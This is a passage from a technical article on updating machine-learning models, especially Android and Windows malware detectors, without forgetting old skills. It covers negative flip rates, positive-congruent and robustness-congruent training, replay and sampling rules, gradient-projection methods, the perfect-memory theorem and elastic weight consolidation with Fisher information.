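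Their main detector was a neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units. Its inputs, called Drebin features, record whether an app has certain characteristics. They also tried a linear classifier, a deeper network that reads the app's sequence of machine instructions, and a second set of features called APIGraph, which adds relations among the app's calls to the operating system.

To judge a continual-learning method, researchers need to compare it with naive fine-tuning, which shows what happens without the method, and joint training, which shows what is achievable with unrestricted data and computing. For joint training, Ghiani and colleagues continued training the existing weights on all data so far. They also tested five established methods: replay with 200 stored apps; A-GEM, which uses stored apps to constrain each training step; EWC and SI, which penalize changes to important weights;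 and LwF, which distils the previous version into the new one. The table gives averages over each update's current and past periods for the main detector. F1 combines recall, the share of malware that the detector catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Training method | F1, ELSA | Malware NFR, ELSA | Malware NFR, TESSERACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 84.5% | 3.17% | 2.92% |
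| Replay | 84.6% | 2.76% | 2.28% |
| A-GEM | 84.7% | 3.46% | 2.83% |
| EWC | 84.5% | 3.38% | 2.93% |
| SI | 84.4% | 3.40% | 2.92% |
| LwF | 85.8% | 1.48% | 1.87% |
| Joint training | 87.8% | 1.16% | 0.54% |

With the linear classifier, the flip rates on ELSA were mostly around 6 per cent, and reached 6.44 per cent for SI with the APIGraph features. Ghiani and colleagues summarize the loss after an update as up to 3–6 per cent of previously detected malware. However, their formula divides by all malware in the test set, so the share of previously detected malware lost is slightly higher than the reported figures.

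The baselines in the table support a narrower conclusion than Ghiani and colleagues' claim that the continual-learning methods limit forgetting but leave many flips. On ELSA, naive fine-tuning was only about three points of F1 behind joint training, so there was little average loss to prevent. EWC, SI and A-GEM did no better than naive fine-tuning on F1 or flip rate. Their flip rates differed by much less than the standard deviations, which were between one and two points. The researchers also set the EWC and SI penalty strengths to only 0.001, which may have been too weak to matter. LwF closed about 84 per cent of the gap in flip rate between naive fine-tuning and joint training on ELSA, and about 40 per cent of the gap in F1.

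Joint training itself produced a flip rate of 1.16 per cent, which is a better reference point than zero. Other methods can still outperform joint training, because its result also depends on how long training lasts and which settings the researchers choose. For example, in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's test with rotated digits, their method reached 86 per cent accuracy after one pass, while an ordinary network trained on shuffled data reached 83 per cent.

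The class-incremental version was much harder. Ghiani and colleagues taught a network to name 100 malware families, adding ten at a time. Joint training reached an average accuracy of 91 per cent, with a flip rate of 1.5 per cent. Replay with 1,000 stored apps reached 78 per cent, with 23 points of forgetting and a flip rate of 7.7 per cent. A-GEM reached only 51 per cent. The dataset has no time order, so the network learned the families in random order rather than the order in which they emerged.

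### Positive-congruent training

Yan and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty to the training objective for departing from the old version's outputs, with extra weight on examples that the old version got right:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_i \left(\alpha + \beta c_i\right)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert z_{\text{new}}(x_i) - z_{\text{old}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

L_new is the ordinary classification loss, and z is the list of raw scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. c_i is 1 if the old version classified example i correctly and 0 otherwise. Yan and colleagues used α = 1, β = 5 and λ = 1. If one raw score changes by 3, the penalty is 6 × 4.5 = 27 when the old answer was right and 4.5 when it was wrong. This makes it easier for the new version to change wrong answers than right ones. Setting β to zero gives ordinary distillation.

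They first tested it by training the same image classifier twice on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The negative flip rate was 6.44 per cent without the penalty, 3.90 with ordinary distillation and 2.35 with extra weight on the examples that the old model got right. The new model's error rate rose from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. Both terms were needed. With α = 0 and β = 1, which ignores the examples that the old model got wrong, the flip rate was still 5.25 per cent. Raising β to 20 increased the flip rate to 6.94 per cent and the error rate by about three points.

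The penalty reduced flips less when the update added categories. A model that knew 500 categories and then learned all 1,000 had a flip rate on the original categories of 8.05 per cent without the penalty and 7.37 per cent with it. In the first experiment, averaging the outputs of 16 separately trained networks, for both the old and the new model, gave a flip rate of 1.70 per cent, lower than with the penalty, and no loss of accuracy. But a deployed system would have to run 16 networks for every image, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical at large scale.

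Ghiani and colleagues added the same penalty, with β = 0.5, to their malware detectors. On its own, it cut the main detector's flip rate from 3.17 to 1.05 per cent on ELSA and from 2.92 to 1.75 per cent on TESSERACT. For the linear classifier with SI and APIGraph features, the rate fell from 6.44 to 1.87 per cent. Without replay, the penalty compares the two versions only on new apps, so its benefit for old apps depends on how similar they are to the new ones. Adding 200 stored apps lowered the TESSERACT rate further, to 1.33 per cent.

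The penalty's effect on detection varied a great deal. On ELSA, the main detector's recall barely changed and its F1 improved by two points. On TESSERACT, recall on current and past apps fell from 84.9 to 81.3 per cent. Ghiani and colleagues also tested each version on current and future periods, where recall fell from 70.8 to 61.9 per cent. The deeper network lost the most recall, falling from 76.3 to 63.9 per cent, while its flip rate fell from 7.08 to 3.35 per cent. Because a detector that catches less malware has fewer detections to lose, the flip rate should be compared with recall. Dividing one by the other gives about 9 per cent without the penalty and 5 with it, which is still an improvement, but a smaller one than the drop in flip rate alone. In the family-naming task, the penalty improved most methods but made almost no difference to A-GEM.

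### Comparing detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate

The deeper network's lower recall may not mean it had become worse at telling malware from benign apps. A detector scores each file and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but causes more false alarms. If an update lowers every score by the same amount, recall falls, but the operator can restore it completely by lowering the threshold by that amount.

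After fitting the benign program B, the two-weight alarm scored the malicious pattern A at 0.1 and B at 0. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 would separate them, but the operator could do this only if other benign files also scored below 0.05.

Ghiani and colleagues report precision and recall, which are enough to estimate the false-alarm rates, given that a tenth of the ELSA apps are malicious. Under naive fine-tuning, the deeper network caught 76 per cent of malware and raised false alarms on about 1.3 per cent of benign apps. With the penalty, it caught 64 per cent and raised false alarms on about 0.6 per cent. These figures alone do not show which version is better. To compare them fairly, the researchers would set each version's threshold so that both raised false alarms on, say, 1 per cent of benign apps, and then compare recall and negative flips.

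Without this step, a detector can easily achieve a good flip rate for malware. A detector that flags every file never misses a malicious one, so its malware flip rate is zero. Precision is a poor substitute because it depends on how common malware is in the test set. A detector that catches 84 per cent of malware and raises false alarms on 1.5 per cent of benign apps has a precision of about 86 per cent when one app in ten is malicious, but only about 36 per cent when one in a hundred is.

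### Losing resistance to attack

An updated model can still classify a file or image correctly but be easier to fool with an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues define a robustness negative flip as an input on which attacks failed against the old model but succeed against the new one. They search for the most damaging alteration separately for each model, within the same limit on its size.

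Angioni and colleagues compared seven published image classifiers designed to resist adversarial attacks. Even when the replacement was more robust on average, about 2 to 6 per cent of test images became newly vulnerable. Ordinary positive-congruent training made this far worse. In one replacement, it reduced the error rate on unaltered images from 12.9 to 5.4 per cent, but the share of images newly vulnerable to attack rose from 5 to 40 per cent. Much of this increase probably came from fine-tuning on unaltered images alone, because the share was 8 per cent when the same procedure included adversarial examples.

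Angioni and colleagues proposed robustness-congruent training, which generates an adversarial example from each training image and minimizes three terms on it: the classification loss, the distance from the outputs of the more robust replacement model, and the distance from the old model's outputs. The last term applies only where the old model withstood the attack. In the same replacement, 4.85 per cent of images became newly vulnerable, compared with 5.25 per cent when the new model was simply installed. The average improvement over simple replacement was 0.18 percentage points on small images and 0.66 on ImageNet, with a sampling error of about half a point in any one rate. The method therefore avoided the damage from careless fine-tuning but removed few of the original flips. They did not test it on data that change over time.

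### Test sets that keep the past

All of these measures depend on which files are in the test set. Suppose an old malware family now accounts for one file in 10,000, and the operator tests each update on 20,000 recent files. The test set will contain two files from that family on average, and has a 14 per cent chance of containing none. If the update destroys the detector's ability to recognize the family, measured accuracy falls by about 0.01 percentage points. If attackers have stopped using the family, testing on current traffic will not detect the loss, however large the sample.

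The operator therefore needs to keep test files from old families even after those families disappear from traffic. A separate score for each family is better than one score per period. If the detector entirely stopped catching a family that made up 2 per cent of January's malware, January's recall would fall by only two percentage points, and gains on other families could offset that. If the detector misses none of 300 representative files from one family, the operator can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of similar files.

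The archived test files have to stay out of the training data, including any replay memory, or the test will measure memorization. Testing on the archive takes far less compute than joint training because scoring a file doesn't change the weights. To count flips, the operator also has to save each version's answer for every test file, since monthly averages don't show which files the detector used to catch.

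## Replaying old data

Replay adds some old examples to each update's training data, so the loss again measures errors on them. In the two-weight alarm, storing file A alone would have been enough. A real archive holds millions of files, so the operator has to choose which to keep and how often to train on them.

### One update, step by step

Suppose an operator has 10,000 newly labelled files this month and a store of 1,000 old ones. The operator first sets the training budget, say one pass through the new files. Each training step then uses 50 new files and 50 that the program draws at random from the store. The pass takes 200 steps, and each stored file comes up about ten times. Afterwards the operator tests the new version on archived test files, releases it, and replaces some of the older files in the store with some of this month's.

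Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, write the objective of such an update as

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{store}}$$

where each term is an average loss and λ sets the weight of the old data. Batches that are half old and half new correspond to λ = 1, which gives the latest month as much weight as all earlier months together. Joint training on twelve equal months would give the eleven older ones eleven times the weight of the newest. If some set of weights fits everything, λ mainly affects the route that training takes. If none does, λ decides which errors remain.

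### Reservoir sampling

An operator who doesn't know how many files will eventually arrive can still keep a fair random sample of them. Reservoir sampling does this with a store of fixed size k:

1. Keep the first k examples.
2. When the nth example arrives, with n greater than k, draw a whole number j at random from 1 to n.
3. If j is at most k, put the new example in slot j and discard the one that was there. Otherwise discard the new example.

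After n examples, each has the same chance, k/n, of being in the store. This is certainly true when n = k, since the store then holds everything. Suppose it is true after n − 1 examples. The nth enters with probability k/n, because k of the n possible draws admit it. An example already in the store loses its slot with probability 1/n, so each earlier example is still there with probability

$$\frac{k}{n-1}\times\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\frac{k}{n}$$

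and the same argument carries over to every later n.

Giving every file an equal chance of being kept can leave the store with no examples of a rare tactic. If a tactic makes up 0.1 per cent of a large archive, a random store of 1,000 files contains one example on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one example, the store needs about 3,000 files. The odds worsen if attackers abandon the tactic, because its share of the archive shrinks as other files are added. Once the archive has doubled without any new examples, the tactic's share is 0.05 per cent and the chance of having none in a store of 1,000 is 61 per cent. If the program deletes the files it discards, the operator can't recover them when the tactic returns.

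### Other rules for choosing examples

One alternative is to balance the store by class, which *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) does greedily. Each class has a quota equal to the size of the store divided by the number of classes seen so far. The sampler accepts an example if its class is new or below quota. When the store is full, it makes room by deleting a random example from the largest class.

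This works for a growing list of malware families, but not for a detector with only two labels. Once the store has its quota of malicious and benign files, the sampler accepts no more of either, so the store keeps only the earliest files. The operator could instead set quotas for malware families or for months, and run reservoir sampling within each. With 50 families and 1,000 places, a family that makes up 0.1 per cent of the archive gets 20 places instead of one. But somebody must first have recognized the tactic as a separate family, and with 2,000 families there aren't enough places for one each.

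iCaRL, a class-incremental method from 2017, keeps typical examples. For each class it adds one example at a time, choosing whichever brings the average features of the stored examples closest to the average of the whole class. It later assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. An unusual variant of a malware family lies far from the family's average, so this rule tends to leave it out of a small store.

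Other rules select for variety. A program can sort the archive into clusters of similar files and keep some from each, which needs no family labels. It can also keep the files with the highest loss, but those include mislabelled files. If 1 per cent of the archive is mislabelled and the program keeps the tenth with the highest loss, up to 10 per cent of the stored files could be mislabelled. MADAR, a replay method for malware, keeps both typical and outlying files.

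### Constraining each training step

Minimizing the loss on a small store can make the model fit those particular examples instead of the old data in general. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore used stored examples only to veto harmful steps. Their method, GEM, computes the gradient g of the new loss and a separate gradient g_k of the loss on stored examples from each earlier task k. It then solves

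$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac12\lVert g-\tilde g\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde g^{\top} g_k \ge 0 \ \text{ for every earlier task } k$$

and takes its step along the result. By the formula for a small step, these conditions stop the loss on any stored task from rising, while still allowing it to fall.

A-GEM simplifies this by using one gradient, g_ref, which it averages over a sample of the whole store. If g and g_ref conflict, it removes the conflicting part:

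$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^{\top} g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^{\top} g_{\text{ref}}}\, g_{\text{ref}} \qquad\text{if } g^{\top} g_{\text{ref}} < 0$$

If the two-weight alarm stores A and uses this rule while it learns B, the first step is unchanged because A's gradient is still zero, and A's score falls to 0.89 as before. From the second step on, the projection lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by equal amounts, so A's score stays at 0.89 while B's falls towards zero. Training ends near (−0.89, 1.78), where both answers are correct. However, the false alarm on B doesn't stop until the 23rd step, compared with the fourth in naive fine-tuning.

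The constraint never restores A's score to 1, so small losses like this one can accumulate over many updates. A-GEM can also allow a step that helps two old malware families a great deal and harms a third almost as much, because the average over old tasks still improves. GEM would block that step, but it needs a gradient for every earlier task at every step. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's tests on handwritten digits, training took 11 seconds for an unprotected network and 77 or 135 seconds for GEM, depending on the benchmark. Neither method protects old files unlike any in the store, which may partly explain why A-GEM did no better than naive fine-tuning on Android malware.

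### Stored outputs and generated examples

A stored label records only the correct class. The network's raw scores also record how confident it was and which other classes it considered likely. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) introduced a method, DER, that saves these scores with each stored example and penalizes later versions for departing from them. It fills the store by reservoir sampling and needs no information about where one task ends and the next begins. A variant, DER++, also saves the true labels:

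$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\overline{\lVert z(x) - z_{\text{stored}}(x)\rVert^2} + \beta\,\overline{\ell(f(x), y)}$$

The bars denote averages over stored examples, z is the current list of raw scores, and ℓ(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss on the true label y. The saved scores preserve the old network's mistakes. The label term penalizes those mistakes, so the two terms conflict. Scores saved before a malware family appeared also contain no useful information about that family.

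Generative replay avoids storing old examples by training a second network to produce imitations of them. *MalCL* (Park, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to malware using a generative adversarial network. A generator turns random numbers into artificial feature vectors (the lists of file characteristics that the classifier reads), and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two networks train against each other until the imitations are hard to distinguish from real vectors. At the next update, the system trains the generator, the discriminator and the malware classifier on a mixture of new files and selected imitations.

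A generator may produce convincing examples of a few families and none of the rest, a failure known as mode collapse. Park and colleagues tried selecting the same number of imitations for every family, and also selecting the most realistic ones regardless of family. They acknowledge that the second rule can leave some families with none. The second rule also labels each imitation with the classifier's prediction, so the classifier's mistakes become training data. Errors can also build up over many updates, because each generator learns partly from the output of the last. Over 11 updates that introduced 100 Windows malware families, the system's average accuracy was 55 per cent, well above that of earlier generative methods but far too low for a product.

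A language model can generate its own replay data. Wang and colleagues take the passages from the new text that most influence the model's predictions, prompt the old version of the model with them, and mix its outputs into the training data. They report less forgetting on both synthetic and real data. The old version can only supply knowledge that it still has and that the prompts bring out, so the method may not protect skills unrelated to the new text.

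### Simple and elaborate methods compared

The full *GDumb* method fills its store using the greedy class-balanced sampler. Whenever somebody needs a classifier, it discards the old weights and trains a new network from scratch on the store alone. Although it is not designed to prevent forgetting, in ten published test settings it matched or beat methods designed for those settings in almost every case, often by large margins. The stores in these tests mostly held from a few hundred to a few thousand images.

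The elaborate methods had access to the entire stream of data but lost to a network trained only on the store, which suggests that they retained little of value from the rest. This result is as much a criticism of the benchmarks as of the methods. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) points out that GDumb ignores all the information outside its store. If a detector has already learned from tens of millions of files, retraining it from scratch on 1,000 would discard most of what it has learned.

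GDumb also had no limit on computation. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) let every method store all past data and limited the computation per update instead of the usual storage. They did this because storage costs much less than training. They calculated that CLEAR, a large benchmark for continual learning, costs at most six cents a month to store, while one training run on it costs about $100.

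The experiments started from a pretrained 50-layer image classifier and updated it 20 times. One data stream contained 580,000 photographs of landmarks in order of upload. Two others added 1,000 new categories to the 1,000 used in pretraining, one in random order and the other a few categories at a time. The baseline was plain replay, which drew training images at random from everything collected so far, with equal numbers per class in most tests. Methods that needed extra computation got fewer training steps. On the landmarks, plain replay got 100 steps per update and distillation got 67, because distillation also runs the old model on every image.

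None of the elaborate methods consistently beat plain replay. The best distillation method trailed replay by about one point on the two category streams (54.9 against 55.9 per cent, and 64.0 against 64.9), but by nine points on the landmarks (26.4 against 35.7). Choosing examples by clustering, high loss or uncertainty did worse than choosing at random, because these rules used half the budget on selection. Balancing the classes used almost none of the budget and improved accuracy by 2.5 points on one stream. Training only on the newest data made the model completely forget its original 1,000 categories.

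The result depends partly on how computation is counted. Prabhu and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes half as much computation as a backward pass. If a forward pass is one unit, a training step takes three units and a distillation step takes four, because it also runs the old model. Distillation should therefore have had 75 steps on the landmarks, not 67. DER++ could have had all 100, because it saves the old model's outputs instead of running it again. Distillation also came closer to plain replay as the computation budget grew. It finished 11.4 points behind when plain replay had 40 steps per update, and 3.9 points behind when plain replay had 400. The tests therefore favour plain replay when computation is scarce and storage is plentiful, but they don't show which files to keep when storage is scarce.

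Recent work on language models finds larger gains from elaborate replay, though without the same control for computation. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on sequences of language tasks, storing 2 per cent of each task's data. The figures are average scores on all tasks after training on the last one.

| Method | Five classification tasks | Fifteen mixed tasks | Fifteen text-generation tasks |
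|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| Plain mixed replay | 65.8 | 65.1 | 34.6 |
| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| Joint training | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

Plain replay closed between 62 and 70 per cent of the gap between naive fine-tuning and joint training, while FOREVER closed between 80 and 85 per cent. FOREVER replays old examples at growing intervals, modelled on human revision schedules, but measures those intervals by how far the weights have moved. During replay it also penalizes departures from the old weights, so the timing may not account for the whole improvement. Feng and colleagues trained all methods for the same number of passes through the data, but the methods may still have used different amounts of computation.

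Lu and colleagues also spaced out replay, and they replayed examples more often when their formula predicted that the model was forgetting them. They trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. Replay at fixed intervals improved average scores by only 0.5 to 0.7 points over no replay, and their method added another 1.4 to 1.7 points. There was little to gain in this short sequence, but in a sequence of 11 tasks, replay at fixed intervals raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics from 52 to 64 per cent.

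### The perfect-memory theorem

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, asked what a method would need in order to rule out forgetting altogether. They start with any pass-or-fail test of performance on a task, such as an error below 5 per cent. Let SAT_i be the set of all weight settings that pass on task i. A method is optimal if, for every possible sequence of tasks, its weights θ_t after task t satisfy

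$$\theta_t \in \text{SAT}_1 \cap \text{SAT}_2 \cap \dots \cap \text{SAT}_t$$

Between tasks, the method may carry forward its weights and any other information it likes.

The two-weight alarm shows why weights alone aren't enough. After it learns A, any weights with w₁ + w₂ above 0.5 are acceptable. When B arrives, both (−0.1, 0.2) and (−1, 2) stop the false alarm, but only the second still catches A. You can't tell this from the old weights, (0.5, 0.5), because they would also fit many other old patterns. To choose correctly for any later pattern, the method has to keep track of all the weights that are still acceptable.

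Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. Settings that pass and fail on exactly the same possible tasks form a group, and the method must be able to recover at least one setting from each group that past tasks have not ruled out. This can take much less space than storing every example. In the alarm case, one copy of A is enough. In general, however, the theorem rules out any fixed limit on how much the method must remember.

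In another theorem, Knoblauch and colleagues argue that an optimal method must solve an NP-hard problem, which is to find a point in the overlap of the old and new sets. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Their simplest example is a linear model that must predict every answer to within a fixed tolerance. This example supports the claim only weakly, because an operator who has stored the old data can find suitable weights with a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The claim is more plausible for neural networks. But fitting a neural network to even one fixed dataset is NP-hard in the worst case, and gradient descent usually does it well enough.

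The assumptions exclude most of what makes updates manageable in practice. The theorems require success on every task in every possible sequence, and the memory result assumes that almost any group of weight settings could be the ones that solve a future task. Real malware changes partly through small modifications to existing programs, so a detector may need far less memory to do well. The definition also excludes cases where the correct answer to an old input has changed, because no weights can then pass every test.

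Knoblauch and colleagues use the memory result to explain why replay did better than penalties on weight changes in earlier comparisons. Stored examples approximate the full set of acceptable weights, while a penalty relies on an assumed shape for that set, which is often wrong. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the theorem applies to perfect methods, so it can't be used to rank imperfect ones.

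### Storage, deletion and old labels

Storage is often cheaper than training, but it is billed every month. The landmark photographs take up 90 gigabytes, which costs about $1.80 a month at the price that Prabhu and colleagues quote. After six months, the total exceeds the $10 they spent on one training run. If an antivirus company kept all 450,000 files that AV-TEST receives each day, at an average of one megabyte each, its monthly bill would grow by about $270 every month and reach roughly $9,700 after three years. A large company can afford this, but a detector that updates itself on a phone cannot store so much data.

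Compression can reduce the space needed to store old examples. *FETCH* (2024) keeps GDumb's balanced sampling but passes each image through a fixed, pretrained network and stores a compressed version of the resulting features. After each task, it retrains only the final classifier. This works only if the fixed network still extracts the features that matter, which is uncertain when a new tactic exploits something the network doesn't capture.

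The law can bar an operator from keeping some data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand, in certain circumstances, that an organization erase their personal data. This affects a store of face images more than a store of malicious programs. Keeping the store small doesn't solve the problem, because an algorithm that picks examples for their training value may keep ones the operator has to delete. Deleting the stored copy may not be enough either. Prabhu and colleagues cite work that reconstructed many training images from a trained network's weights, so removing a person's data might require making the model forget it. A generator trained on that data could have the same problem.

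A store can also be too small to represent the old data. In the monthly update example, each stored file comes up ten times per update, so one that stays for three years comes up 360 times. The detector may memorize it without learning to recognize related files. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 100 categories of photographs with different store sizes. Its accuracy rose from 48.7 per cent with 200 images, or two per category, to 65.4 per cent with 5,120. iCaRL's accuracy rose only from 43.6 to 50.8 per cent. A larger store doesn't have to lengthen training. The operator can still draw 10,000 old files per update, but from a store of 100,000, so that most of the draws are different files.

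Repetition also makes wrong labels more harmful. If a scanner called a malicious file benign and the file entered the store, every later update would train the detector to let it through. A stored label can also become wrong later if the rule linking inputs to answers changes, and replaying it then makes it harder for the model to learn the new rule. The operator should check the labels again before each update and replace any saved outputs based on a corrected label. For a store of 1,000 files, that takes one more round of scanning.

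## Penalizing changes to the model

An operator who can't keep old files can still limit how much each update changes the model. The simplest way is to add a penalty on squared weight change to the loss on the new data:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{s}{2}\sum_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^*\right)^2$$

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i before the update, and s is the strength of the penalty. The operator can read every θ*_i from the deployed model, so no old data is needed.

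In the two-weight alarm, the malicious pattern A should score 1, the benign program B should score 0, and a score above 0.5 raises the alarm. If the operator fine-tunes the detector on B with this penalty, training ends at

$$\text{score of } A = 1 - \frac{1.125}{s + 1.25}, \qquad \text{score of } B = \frac{0.75\,s}{s + 1.25}$$

| Strength s | Score of A | Score of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | misses A |
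| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.21 | misses A |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.46 | both correct |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.60 | false alarm on B |

Any penalty strength between 1 and 2.5 gives two correct answers. But all these solutions lie on the straight line that naive fine-tuning follows from (0.5, 0.5) to (−0.1, 0.2), so the penalty has the same effect as stopping training early.

### Elastic weight consolidation

A plain penalty holds every weight equally firmly, including weights that the old skills don't need. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which gives each weight its own importance F_i:

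$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta_i^*\right)^2$$

They compare the penalty to springs that pull the weights back to their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most.

Ideally, the update would minimize the old and new losses together. Without the old data, EWC estimates the rise in the old loss with the curvature formula, ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights. As before, this assumes that the old training reached an optimum and that the weights stay near it. To save storage, EWC also keeps only the diagonal of H, which ignores interactions between weights. For a network with a million weights, the full matrix has a trillion entries and the diagonal has a million.

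Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the same penalty from probability theory. The old data make some weight settings more probable than others. The researchers approximate this distribution with a bell curve for each weight, centred on its old value. The curve is narrow if the old data determine the weight precisely and wide if they don't. The update then uses these curves as the prior and combines them with the new data.

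### Fisher information

EWC uses the Fisher information as its measure of importance. For weight i, the definition is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}$$

To estimate a weight's importance, a program takes an old input x and draws a label y with the probabilities that the old model assigns to the labels. It then computes how quickly the log-probability of that label changes with the weight, squares the result, and averages over many inputs and labels. The operator has to do this while they still have the old data, but afterwards they need only the importances.

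The Fisher information is never negative, and near an optimum it matches the second derivative of the loss. When Sanders and Harang (2023) estimated the second derivatives directly in *Catastrophic Forgetting in the Context of Model Updates*, about a third of the estimates came out negative. A negative importance rewards the model for moving a weight away from its old value, which ruined their model.

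For the two-weight alarm, suppose the model predicts a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on the score. The Fisher information for each weight is then the square of that weight's feature. Both features of A equal 1, so both weights have importance 1, and EWC is identical to the plain penalty with λ = s.

The two penalties differ when an old skill depends on only some of the weights. If A's features were (0, 2), the importances would be 0 and 4. Training with EWC would then fix the false alarm by lowering w₁ to −0.25. This change would incur no penalty, and A would still score 1. Training with the plain penalty would change both weights and reduce A's score.

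With the original features, a penalty that kept the interaction between the weights would be (s/2)(Δ₁ + Δ₂)². Lowering w₁ by 1.5 and raising w₂ by 1.5 would add no penalty, so training would reach the exact solution, (−1, 2), at any positive strength s. EWC's penalty for the same move is 2.25λ, because it penalizes each change separately. The full matrix in this example contains only ones, so it has rank 1, which means a single list of numbers describes it completely. For image generators, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a rank-1 approximation that takes about as much storage as the diagonal but keeps some interactions.

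### Importance measured during training

Synaptic intelligence (SI) measures each weight's importance while the model is learning the old task. At each training step, it estimates how much the weight contributed to the fall in the loss by multiplying the negative of the weight's gradient by the change in the weight. It then adds up these contributions and divides the total by the square of the weight's net change over the task.

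Suppose the alarm learned A in very small steps, starting from weights of (0, 0). Each weight would move by 0.5 and account for 0.25 of the drop in loss from 0.5 to 0. SI would give each weight an importance of 0.25/0.5² = 1, the same as its Fisher information. However, a weight that already had a good value before training hardly moves, so SI may give it little importance even if the old skill depends on it. This could be a problem for a detector that starts from a well-trained earlier version.

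### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. Each new task used the same images with their pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Without protection, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. An equal penalty on all weights preserved much of the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly. EWC let it learn a series of such tasks with only a modest rise in error. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on shuffled and rotated digits in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

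Shuffled pixels are an unusual kind of drift. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues shuffled most of each image, the tasks relied on largely different weights in the early layers, so protecting the weights used for one task left plenty free for the next. New malware often resembles old malware, so detecting both may rely on more of the same weights.

Their second test used sets of ten Atari games and returned to each game repeatedly. They scored each game from 0, for random play, to 1, for human level or better. An unprotected network's total stayed below 1 out of 10. With EWC, one network learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks. The agent also had a few weights specific to each game and trained on stored recent play from each game, so EWC was not its only protection.

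To check the importance estimates, the researchers added random noise to the weights of a network that played a single game. Noise concentrated on low-importance weights did less damage than the same amount of noise spread evenly over all weights. But noise confined to changes that, according to the Fisher information, should have had no effect did just as much damage as the noise on low-importance weights. The estimates therefore identified some weights as safe to change when they were not.

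Such mistakes can make forgetting worse than it would be with no penalty. Suppose an estimate wrongly gave w₂ in the alarm an importance of zero. Training would leave w₁ at 0.5 and lower w₂ to −1, bringing B's score to 0 without incurring any penalty. A would then score −0.5, compared with 0.1 after naive fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that a penalty preserves old knowledge only if every weight involved has substantial importance, a condition they consider unrealistic for factual knowledge. Their theory predicts that penalties only slow forgetting, and their experiments with EWC agreed with it.

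### Confident predictions and wrong labels

Many programs compute the Fisher information using each example's true label instead of the model's own label probabilities. This shortcut, called the empirical Fisher, can make the penalty vanish. The alarm fits A exactly, so the gradient of A's loss is zero and both empirical importances are zero. EWC then becomes naive fine-tuning at any penalty strength. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports a real case in which the importances were computed after training had converged, and the penalty was only about a ten-thousandth of the loss on the data. The remedy was to compute them earlier, at the tenth pass through the data.

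Liu and Chang (2026) point out in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* that classifiers have the same problem. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability p, the importance of the final-layer weights for that class is proportional to (1 − p)². As the model becomes more confident and p rises from 60 to 99 per cent, this factor falls from 0.16 to 0.0001, a 1,600-fold drop. With the proper Fisher information, the factor is p(1 − p), which falls only 24-fold over the same range. To fix this, Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the raw scores when computing importance, so that confident correct answers count heavily.

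The empirical Fisher also gives mislabelled examples great influence, because the model fits them badly. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) trained a small two-class network on data with 5 per cent of the labels flipped, and the mislabelled examples accounted for 78 per cent of the total importance. In a malware detector, the penalty might therefore mainly protect the weights that matter for mislabelled files. Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the gradient at the network's output, which reduced the mislabelled examples' share to about 5 per cent. In a separate test on images, this correction improved accuracy by 2 percentage points over EWC, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1. It made no clear difference on a set of language tasks.

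### Choosing the strength

Published descriptions of EWC often don't explain how the researchers computed the Fisher information. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five ways of computing it. In the hardest test, ten categories of small images were split into five tasks of two categories each, and the model received each image along with the task it came from. The table gives each method's final accuracy at its best penalty strength, averaged over 30 runs.

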